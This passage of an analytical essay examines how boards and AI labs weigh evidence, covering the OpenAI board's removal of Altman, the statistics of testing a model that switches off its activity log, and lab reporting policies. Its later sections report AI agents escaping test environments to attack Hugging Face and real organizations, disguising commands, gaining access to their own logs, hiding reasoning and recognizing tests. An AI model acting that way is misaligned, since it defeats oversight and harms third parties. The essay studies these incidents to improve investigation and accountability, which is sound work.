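Both fears were reasonable, but the secrecy did damage. Directors who can't reopen a document can't easily check it against what a witness later tells them, or give it to an investigator. The memo survived, and lawyers later questioned him about it page by page. It would have been safer for the independent directors to hire their own law firm and have it hold the only copy.

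To keep the matter from Altman, the board also had to avoid asking anyone close to him about it. The memo and the deposition point to six people (Lightcap, Kwon and four other colleagues) who could have confirmed or denied some of the claims. If each had a 10 percent chance of tipping Altman off, the chance that at least one would was 47 percent. A board that expected him to persuade wavering directors had some reason to avoid that risk. But it could have started with written records and waited to call the six until a day or two before it was ready to confront him.

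Sutskever brought the complaint, supplied the file, and then voted on it. Investigators' guidance would have had him stand aside, but the board's small size made that very hard. Four of the six directors signed the document that ended Altman's employment on November 16, and without Sutskever there would have been only three, short of a majority.

### Claims that a record could settle

Some of the accusations concerned specific statements or omissions that someone could have checked. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes several. Others come from the trial, including Toner's testimony, reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), and McCauley's, reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

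| What the directors or Murati alleged | Who or what could settle it | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Altman said a joint safety board had approved three GPT-4 features, but it had approved one | The safety board's records | Whether he knew |
| He said OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from that board's review, but they hadn't | Kwon | Whether he had misunderstood Kwon |
| He didn't tell directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund | The fund's papers and the directors' minutes | Whether he meant to hide it |
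| He didn't tell them that ChatGPT was about to launch | Emails to directors before the launch | Whether he thought it important enough to mention |
| He misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board | McCauley and that director | Very little, if both remember it clearly |

The safety board in the first two rows was a body that OpenAI ran with Microsoft, its largest investor, to review models before release. Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that only one had approval. This is the most useful of the five allegations because Altman's statement concerned safety, he made it to the directors themselves, and its truth didn't depend on anyone's impression of him. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming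 only "somewhat less slapdash" over time, so its records may have been patchy. Even so, the directors should have been able to get a list of approvals with one email to whoever ran the safety board.

Directors also learned that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that Altman hadn't told them. This omission is harder to hold against him than a false statement, because the directors had to know when he found out about the test and whether he should have realized that they needed to be told.

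Murati later gave first-hand testimony about the Turbo episode. She said Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she then made sure the model went through the review.

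The accusation had become broader by the time of the trial. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the expert said that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But if Murati was describing the same model, as she seems to have been, the model did get a safety review. Her evidence supports a narrower accusation, that Altman misreported a lawyer's opinion to a colleague, who then caught the error.

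Altman's personal ownership of the $175 million startup fund isn't in dispute, and directors were surprised to learn of it. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, he testified that he never received any money from the fund. He also testified that he held the position temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced adverse tax consequences. If the fund's accounts support his testimony, it fully answers the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but it doesn't explain why the directors were surprised.

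### Honest mistakes and a pattern

None of these items was the sole reason for the dismissal. Toner testified that the board spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause". McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns". Murati, quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), was worried that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite".

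In an interview quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner said the directors put up with this for years because Altman could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation". Eventually, she said, the four who dismissed him concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. The case against him was that so many explanations couldn't all be true, though any one of them might well have been.

A pattern of false statements is stronger evidence of dishonesty than any single one, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a chief executive makes 500 factual statements to directors in a year and is honestly mistaken in 1 percent of them. Someone who looks for false statements will find five, and screenshots of all five together will make the executive look like a liar. Directors can learn little from the number of errors unless they also know how many statements were right.

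The direction of the errors is more informative. If honest mistakes are as likely to hurt the speaker as to help, the chance that all five would favor the chief executive is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. But this calculation holds only if the collector also kept the errors that went the other way, and a memo written to support a dismissal is unlikely to include those. Sutskever's 52 pages could show that Altman had a lot to explain, but not how often he was honest with people.

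On September 30, 2022, more than a year before Altman's dismissal, Murati wrote down her complaints about his management and apparently gave them to him. She described "constant panic" and shifting priorities, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly because she didn't want to hear them from others. She wrote this too early to have invented the complaints for a lawsuit or a boardroom fight. The complaints support the charge that he undermined his executives, but they contain almost nothing about lying. Murati testified that her criticism was "completely management related".

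The memo used the word "lying" loosely. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever what the lying had been in the episode with the other researcher, he answered that Altman had told the two of them conflicting things. Telling two ambitious colleagues what each wants to hear is a serious fault in a manager, but it is worse to tell directors that a safety body has approved something it hasn't, because directors who can't rely on such statements can't oversee the company. The directors would have made a better case by putting the false statements to the board on one page and the rest in an appendix.

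Altman denies the pattern. He testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and disagreed with the four witnesses (Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley) who had accused him under oath of lying to or misleading them. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) account of his testimony. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He conceded that he had occasionally lied and had heard people call him deceptive.

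His "misunderstandings" can explain most of the rows in the table. A busy executive can mishear a lawyer, lose track of which features have cleared review, or think a product launch too minor for the board. They explain the last row less well, because whether one director wants another removed is a simple fact that an executive can check with a phone call. Toner has said that he made the claim to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic, a rival lab, at OpenAI's expense. The paper had annoyed others too, including Sutskever, who thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her.

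### What the board told staff and the public

The board announced the dismissal in a blog post on Friday, November 17. It said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence in him. It gave no example. Altman testified that the directors told him nothing more. He said he warned them that announcing it this way would cause chaos and was "a terrible way to execute it", and that they replied it was too late to stop.

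Others soon supplied the missing explanation. On Saturday Lightcap told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business or safety practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. In testimony that is also second-hand, McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". On Sunday the board issued another statement, which referred to Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" but still contained nothing that an employee could check.

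At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to quit if they did neither. Microsoft had offered to hire everyone who left. By Monday, more than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, had signed a letter threatening to leave. In it, they attacked the process by which the board had removed Altman. Murati's signature came first. Sutskever, who also signed, testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

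The employees' reaction was sensible on the evidence they had. They had worked with Altman, in some cases for years, and the accusation against him came without particulars from directors most of them hardly knew. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which was now in doubt. Even someone who thought it quite likely that Altman had misled the board might have doubted that this was serious enough to justify losing the company.

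The directors had reasons to keep quiet. Giving details could have led Altman to sue, and the most detailed evidence came from Murati, who according to Toner was "totally uninterested" in telling her team that she had influenced the decision. But those reasons applied to only part of what the directors knew. They had firsthand knowledge of the three GPT-4 features, the startup fund and the ChatGPT launch. They could have told employees on Friday, without exposing anybody, that Altman had reported three safety approvals when there was one. Altman could then have answered, and employees could have argued about the evidence instead of whether there had been a coup.

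Altman doubts that the board gave its full reason. He told the jury that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). A text message he sent early that Monday gives him some support. When Murati told him that the directors were convinced he had to go, he asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He wrote that long before any lawsuit, so he probably believed it. This is a fair point against the board, since directors who couldn't trust anything their chief executive said should not have asked him back within a day. But they may have panicked, or one or two of them may have been exploring terms.

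### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023 to review the events. The firm held dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the result and published a summary of a few paragraphs. The announcement mentions the firm's briefings to the committee but no written report.

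The summary criticized the former directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected to reduce the company's management problems and hadn't foreseen that they would destabilize it. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

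WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because they were worried about the company's finances, how fast it was developing its technology, whether its products were safe and secure, or what it had told customers, partners and investors. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee recommended endorsing the decision to rehire him. The board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

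The summary of WilmerHale's review was more favorable to the former directors than people usually remember. It said that their public post had accurately recounted their decision and their reasons, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's suspicion that they were hiding something. Very little conduct mandates the removal of a chief executive, so the useful question was whether Altman's conduct justified the loss of trust. The summary doesn't answer that question, and it omits how many GPT-4 features had approval, what Kwon had told Altman, and whether Altman had misled one director about another. WilmerHale may have established all of this, but readers learned only what the committee concluded.

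The finding about safety fits Murati's description of her concerns as managerial and Lightcap's message to staff, but WilmerHale did not go so far as to conclude that safety had nothing to do with Altman's removal. Two of the specific complaints were about what Altman had said on safety reviews. The finding and these complaints are compatible if the directors weren't worried that GPT-4 was dangerous but were worried that they would never find out from Altman if a later model was. McCauley testified that the directors doubted what Altman was telling them. She also described growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing OpenAI's for-profit arm, at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher".

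Critics can also point to who commissioned the review. Altman testified that he would return only if the old board was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors on the committee, joined under that arrangement. In the review's favor, both were prominent outsiders with reputations to protect, the firm had wide access, and the summary contains findings awkward for Altman. When asked, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but that he had been too far removed to judge the investigation itself. If OpenAI had published a finding on each allegation, nobody would need to rely on the committee's reputation. Among other reforms, the new board set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

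### Two years later, under oath

The spring 2026 trial did not test these complaints, because the jury never had to decide whether Altman was honest. The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict on May 18, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's win is therefore not evidence either way about the three GPT-4 features.

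The testimony is still stronger evidence than the earlier interviews and leaks, because witnesses faced penalties for lying and opposing lawyers could press them. But the lawyers chose questions that served their own side. Molo opened his questioning of Altman with "Are you completely trustworthy?" and spent more than ten minutes on people who had called him a liar, until the judge told him to move on. She also reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence". OpenAI argued that Musk was attacking a competitor out of jealousy. Its lawyer used Sutskever's deposition to show how little of the memo he had verified, and asked about Toner's professional links to people at Anthropic.

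The witnesses' motives are a more useful test here than their manner. Murati and Sutskever both run companies that compete with OpenAI, which gives them a reason to make Altman look bad. Sutskever also told the court that he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Evidence that might have forced Altman out put that fortune at risk, so Sutskever's refusal to withdraw his criticism deserves some weight. Altman had the most to lose, but an honest man in his position would have denied the accusations just as firmly.

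Even sincere witnesses disagreed about events they had both attended. On the weekend after the dismissal, the remaining directors held a call with Anthropic about a possible merger. Sutskever testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of the idea than he was, and that Toner had seemed the most supportive. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly denied having arranged the call and said he was wrong about the other directors. Their accounts differed even though only a handful of people took part and the weekend was one of the most dramatic of their careers. Minutes, if anyone took them, would settle the question. A board especially needs careful notes of who said what when it is about to accuse its chief executive of saying different things to different people.

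### Why the removal failed

The directors had enough evidence to lose confidence in Altman, but much less than they needed to convince anyone else. Three of them had heard some of the disputed statements themselves, and two of the company's most senior executives had brought further complaints. The directors might have confirmed or refuted two of the accusations by spending a few days with the safety board's files and talking to Kwon.

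But better evidence would probably not have been enough. Murati had supplied much of the evidence the board had, and over the weekend she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive. She knew the case as well as anyone outside the board, yet she worked to get him back. She explained in court that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever, who wrote the memo, voted to reinstate Altman and expressed regret for his part in the board's actions. Neither has said that the evidence turned out to be wrong, but both had decided that acting on it would do too much harm.

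OpenAI's board had complete legal power, but that power turned out to depend on employees who could quit. McDonald's directors could replace Easterbrook because his managers and restaurants carried on without him, whereas OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft almost overnight. When executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, Toner answered, by Sutskever's account, that this would be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of a nonprofit's purpose, but it was a disastrous thing to say to people who were deciding whether to resign.

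The poor explanation made that weakness worse, and it was the easiest failure to avoid. If employees had seen three or four documented false statements, some would have wanted to hear Altman's answers before signing anything, and even a week's delay might have changed what Murati and Sutskever thought was at stake. It might also have changed nothing, because more than 750 people were defending their work and their shares as well as their chief executive, and Altman would have had an explanation for each statement.

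The directors could have found out in advance whether their main witness, Murati, would support them. They made her interim chief executive and counted on her to steady the company, but she and the directors were each waiting for the other to make the decision legitimate. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Before anyone signed anything on November 16, one of the directors should have asked Murati what she would tell her staff the next day.

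## What evidence supports a claim that an AI model is dangerous

OpenAI's directors had to judge Altman from documents and people's memories of what he had said. Claims by Larkfield's tester can be checked more directly, because anyone with access to the model can repeat her trials if she writes down enough for a stranger to follow.

### A report that another team can repeat

Her memo could read like this:

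> In March I ran build 41 of the new model through 200 trials, ten each of 20 office tasks, on the settings we ship to customers. In three trials it switched off the activity log. All three were trials of the same task, archiving old files on a nearly full disk. I hadn't mentioned the log or tried to provoke the model. Full transcripts of all 200 trials are in the test archive. The model may have switched off the log to save disk space. I haven't checked this, but repeating the task with an emptier disk would take a day. Our safety framework doesn't mention this log. The closest rule is the threshold for models that evade their users' control, and I don't know whether this reaches it. I'm asking for a one-week delay so that a second team can repeat the trials on its own machines.

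The build number matters because developers keep changing a model until launch. A colleague who tests a different build, such as build 43, and sees no problem may wrongly conclude that the employee who raised the concern made a mistake. The employee saved all 200 transcripts because the three alarming ones can't show how often the model didn't touch the log.

The tester also reports how hard she tried to draw out the behavior. If a model hides its actions after a week of coaxing, she has shown that it can, but if it does so unprompted on an office task, she has also shown that it sometimes will. Effort matters even more when a test finds no dangerous behavior. If a tester tries for ten minutes to make a model build a weapon and fails, the failure may reflect her lack of skill.

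If someone reporting a dangerous model names the capability threshold she thinks it has reached, readers can tell what should happen if she is right. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical designation, for the hacking ability of its Astra model. OpenAI had earlier thought that Astra might be that capable, and then ran more evaluations. The designation means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Someone who claims that a model meets this definition needs evidence for each part of it, and one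 break-in at a badly defended system wouldn't be enough.

Customers lose the record of what the model did whether it was hiding something or, as the tester suggests, saving space on a full disk. The explanation still affects the remedy, because Larkfield could fix a disk-space problem in an afternoon but might have to retrain a model that avoids scrutiny.

### Three failures in 200 runs

The 1.5 percent failure rate the tester measured would mean 15,000 failures in a million uses. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, runs from roughly 0.3 to 4.3 percent, or about 3,000 to 43,000 failures in a million uses. The estimate is imprecise, but even the low end of the range is far from zero failures.

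Suppose she had seen no failures. If the true rate were 1.5 percent, the chance of 200 clean runs in a row would be

0.985^200 = 4.9 percent.

A higher rate of dangerous behavior makes 200 clean runs less likely, so that result is good evidence that the rate is below about 1.5 percent, but not that it is much lower. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of clean runs.

| Result | Plausible rates | Failures in a million uses |
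|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 200 runs | 0.3% to 4.3% | 3,000 to 43,000 |
| 0 failures in 200 runs | 0 to 1.5% | 0 to 15,000 |
| 0 failures in 3,000 runs | 0 to 0.1% | 0 to 1,000 |
| 0 failures in 300,000 runs | 0 to 0.001% | 0 to 10 |

An executive who calls a model safe after 200 clean runs may be accepting thousands of failures. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does. If the model fails 15,000 times, misspelled file names would be a nuisance, but unlogged bank transfers could ruin people.

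These projections assume that customers use the model for the same mix of tasks as the tester did, which is probably not true here. The model failed in three of the ten trials that involved archiving files on a nearly full disk, and in none of the other 190. At a 30 percent failure rate on that task, a million uses would produce 300 failures if one use in 1,000 involves it, and 60,000 if one in five does. With only ten trials, the actual rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Larkfield would learn more by running the archiving task another 100 times and finding out how often customers need it than by repeating all 20 tasks.

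### When the test differs from real use

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

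The 21 percent figure applies to a lab that plans to run the same exercise on the same settings, and even the low end of the interval, about 10 percent, is reason enough for the lab not to go ahead. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. The figure should not be multiplied by the number of people who use Claude, since hardly any of them ask it to hack a network with its safeguards off.

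Good behavior in a test can mislead if the model recognizes the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested when Anthropic put it in staged scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, according to Anthropic's published evaluation (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic declined to report the full results because it wasn't confident that they showed how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

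A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four exercises in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live. To test whether the models acted this way only because they thought nothing was real, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could repeat the analysis.

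Changing one condition and running the model again is a better way to test a rival explanation than arguing about what the model believed. This doesn't settle how the model would treat an ordinary customer. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but it is a separate claim that needs its own tests.

Testers also read a model's written reasoning to learn why it did something. This evidence is becoming weaker because more advanced models reach complex conclusions while showing less of their work, as Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm*.

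### A second team or a worried office

Suppose Larkfield's engineers think it equally likely that the model switched off the log and that something was wrong with the tester's machine. Twenty colleagues then read her memo and tell the vice president that they are worried. Their concern is based on the same memo, so it adds no evidence, and the probability that the model switched off the log stays at 50 percent.

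A second team repeats the 200 trials on its own machines. If the model fails 1.5 percent of the time, the team has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If a fault in the tester's machine caused the original failures, that chance might be 2 percent. Seeing at least one failure would therefore raise the probability that the model is responsible from 50 to about 98 percent.

A clean result is harder to interpret. If the only possibilities were a 1.5 percent failure rate and a broken machine, 200 clean runs would lower the probability to about 5 percent. But if the true rate is 0.3 percent, at the bottom of the tester's interval, a team would get 200 clean runs more than half the time, and the probability would fall only to 36 percent. A report that a team couldn't reproduce a failure therefore means very little unless it includes the number of attempts.

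The second team should write its own test software, because if it reuses the tester's, it may repeat her mistake. Reading her transcripts can catch a misreading, but only new runs can show whether the behavior happens again. When AISI and Anthropic each reported on the Mythos 5 runs, for example, they were interpreting the same set of events.

Outsiders faced the same problem in November 2026, when Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Axios. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for it. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

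The article gives almost no data, leaving out which tests the models defeated, in how many runs, and under what conditions. Two dozen people may have watched separate tests or heard about the same incident. Some of them thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

A spokesperson for OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the remarks Axios quoted, neither spokesperson disputed what the employees described, but companies rarely discuss unreleased models, so the lack of a denial isn't an admission.

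So many worried insiders are easily enough to justify an inquiry, but their fears don't establish how dangerous any particular model is. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions whose answers would help, including how long the models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the lab has tried to get a model to consistently fool its monitors. Under the paper's proposal, labs could give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders and publish only summaries. An employee who shares the fears in the Axios article could ask management the same questions and attach any answers to a report.

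### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and its security team reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to SmarterX. Those records were especially valuable as evidence because OpenAI did not control them.

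Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covered two accounts published on August 26. OpenAI wrote one, a 37-page investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the other, a 91-page analysis. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

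METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually candid about its evidence. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

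At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can show how the attackers behaved, but not how many agents saw the messages and stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out that the records were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. METR could then estimate that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

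The researchers also checked one set of records against the other by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, although many transcripts had small gaps.

About 7 percent of the transcripts were partly false because the agent had disguised at least one of the commands it ran. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out better-disguised ones. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to a system running the software that stored the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. A log is normally the best record made at the time, but not if the model being logged can edit it. Before a test begins, labs should arrange for logs to be copied somewhere the model can't reach.

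The researchers had far too much material to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It missed a large amount of data for one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR didn't catch it lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. A company investigator wouldn't let a colleague of the subject summarize the evidence, and where possible a lab should avoid using a model involved in an incident to analyze that incident.

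OpenAI chose the dates that the review covered and could remove confidential information from the published version. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that some of its drafting and editing decisions reflected a worry about discouraging other labs from inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, and the detail about gaps and errors makes them easier to believe.

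The review did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report acknowledged that in the weeks before the attack, the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Several researchers also told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May. An engineer who found one of those boards in May could have written a good risk report, with transcripts, without guessing what the agents would do in July.

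METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would be able to run the models involved and study the training data. They could then test explanations of an incident, which they mostly could not do in six days with only transcripts.

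### How Anthropic searched its own records

Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, which it disclosed on July 30, 2026. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Gathering files for an outside review by METR led Anthropic to notice these transcripts in August, before the review began. They contained a fourth break-in, from January.

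Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about how widespread such incidents are, but four incidents are too few to test the search well. A search that catches only 80 percent of such incidents would still find all four 41 percent of the time. Anthropic could measure the miss rate by hiding a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

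Less serious actions can take longer to surface. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing sample tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The records confirmed that the incident had happened and had done little damage.

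Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic noticed the tip. It discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). The police could see only one more dubious message, while Anthropic had the transcript showing where it came from. A lab that lets a model use the live internet therefore has to search its transcripts promptly, because the people affected often can't recognize what happened.

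Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call to Philadelphia, sorts the cases into four kinds and describes their real-world impact as minimal. It names none of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are fair, but without the names, outsiders can check the Philadelphia case only because the police spoke publicly. For the other cases, readers have Anthropic's assessment and the fact that Anthropic notified every government agency involved, which gives those agencies a chance to object.

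### Making the developer argue for safety

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial, error and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior. A safety case would also have to show that the company's safeguards work, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out for each stage in November. OpenAI keeps models in sealed-off test environments during research, tests and closely monitors their behavior when staff use them, and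 guards against misuse and misbehavior after release.

Suppose Larkfield's safety case includes the claim that customers can catch the model's mistakes because the log records everything it does. The tester's three transcripts disprove that claim. She doesn't have to show that anyone will get hurt, or even measure the failure rate, whereas Challenger's engineers had to prove that their boosters would fail. Larkfield might reply that the log fails less than once in 10,000 uses, but at that rate the chance of three failures in 200 runs is below one in half a million. The company would have to fix the log or find an argument for safety that doesn't depend on it.

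The main objection to safety cases is that the developer both writes and judges them. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argued that the company's own models posed no significant risk of sabotage. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. People who want to launch a product will tend to believe a well-written argument for launching it. They may also miss a hazard that the argument leaves out, and employees can't point out the omission unless the company lets them read the safety case.

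Outside review helps establish whether a model is dangerous. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave METR existing internal material on the sabotage risk of Anthropic's models and answered METR's questions. The EU's Code of Practice generally requires signatories to have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, and Kodama and Chen note that it recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organizations would work on its premises under agreed rules on scope, disputes and publication.

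Developers can reach conclusions that are inconvenient for them, as OpenAI did when it designated Astra as Critical and had to add stronger safeguards. But OpenAI then decided whether those safeguards were good enough. A lab could make its safety cases more credible by letting an outside reviewer pick a few claims at random and rerun the tests behind them. If the lab couldn't predict which claims would be picked, it would have a reason to test them all properly.

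## Reporting procedures at AI labs and the disputes that tested them

An employee who finds a flaw in a safety case must still report it to someone who can act on it. Of the large American labs, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a policy for such reports.

OpenAI published a three-page policy for raising concerns in October 2024. Earlier that year, critics had attacked the company for making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, a requirement it has since dropped, according to The Information. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced the policy with the 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

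Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025 and revised it in early 2026. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's safety framework. Unpublished policies cover other misconduct, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin that advises lab employees.

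### Two policies compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Good faith | A reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred, or that a safety concern needs more attention | A standard that protects honest mistakes |
| Detail | No list, but a vague report may go no further | Guidance on what a report should contain |
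| Recipient | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or an anonymous line for misconduct; Compliance or the line for unresolved safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, including for anonymous reports |
| Conflicts of interest | A check before anyone takes on a misconduct report | Reports about the officer go to the president |
| Deadlines | For misconduct, acknowledgment in 2 business days and an update within 30 days | No fixed dates |
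| Board notice | At the company's discretion | Regular updates on substantial cases, under the RSP's 2024 version |
| Feedback | The outcome, within limits, or for safety concerns, notice that the review is over | No promised date |

Neither company requires the reporter to prove anything. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, gives both policies ten out of ten for protecting people who make honest mistakes. OpenAI's definition of good faith is easy for engineers to meet, because a tester needs only a reasonable belief that someone should look again. Knowingly raising a false or misleading concern counts as bad faith. A sincere but unreasonable belief fits neither definition, and the policy leaves the position of someone who reports one unclear.

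The companies differ most in how they treat informal conversations. Anthropic's policy does not count them as reports, so an engineer there who has argued about a skipped evaluation for a month may have no report on file. OpenAI prefers safety concerns to start in conversation, because resolving them can be "a high context endeavor", and it expects managers to escalate promptly what they hear. Without a dated formal report, however, an OpenAI employee could find it hard to show later that the conversation took place.

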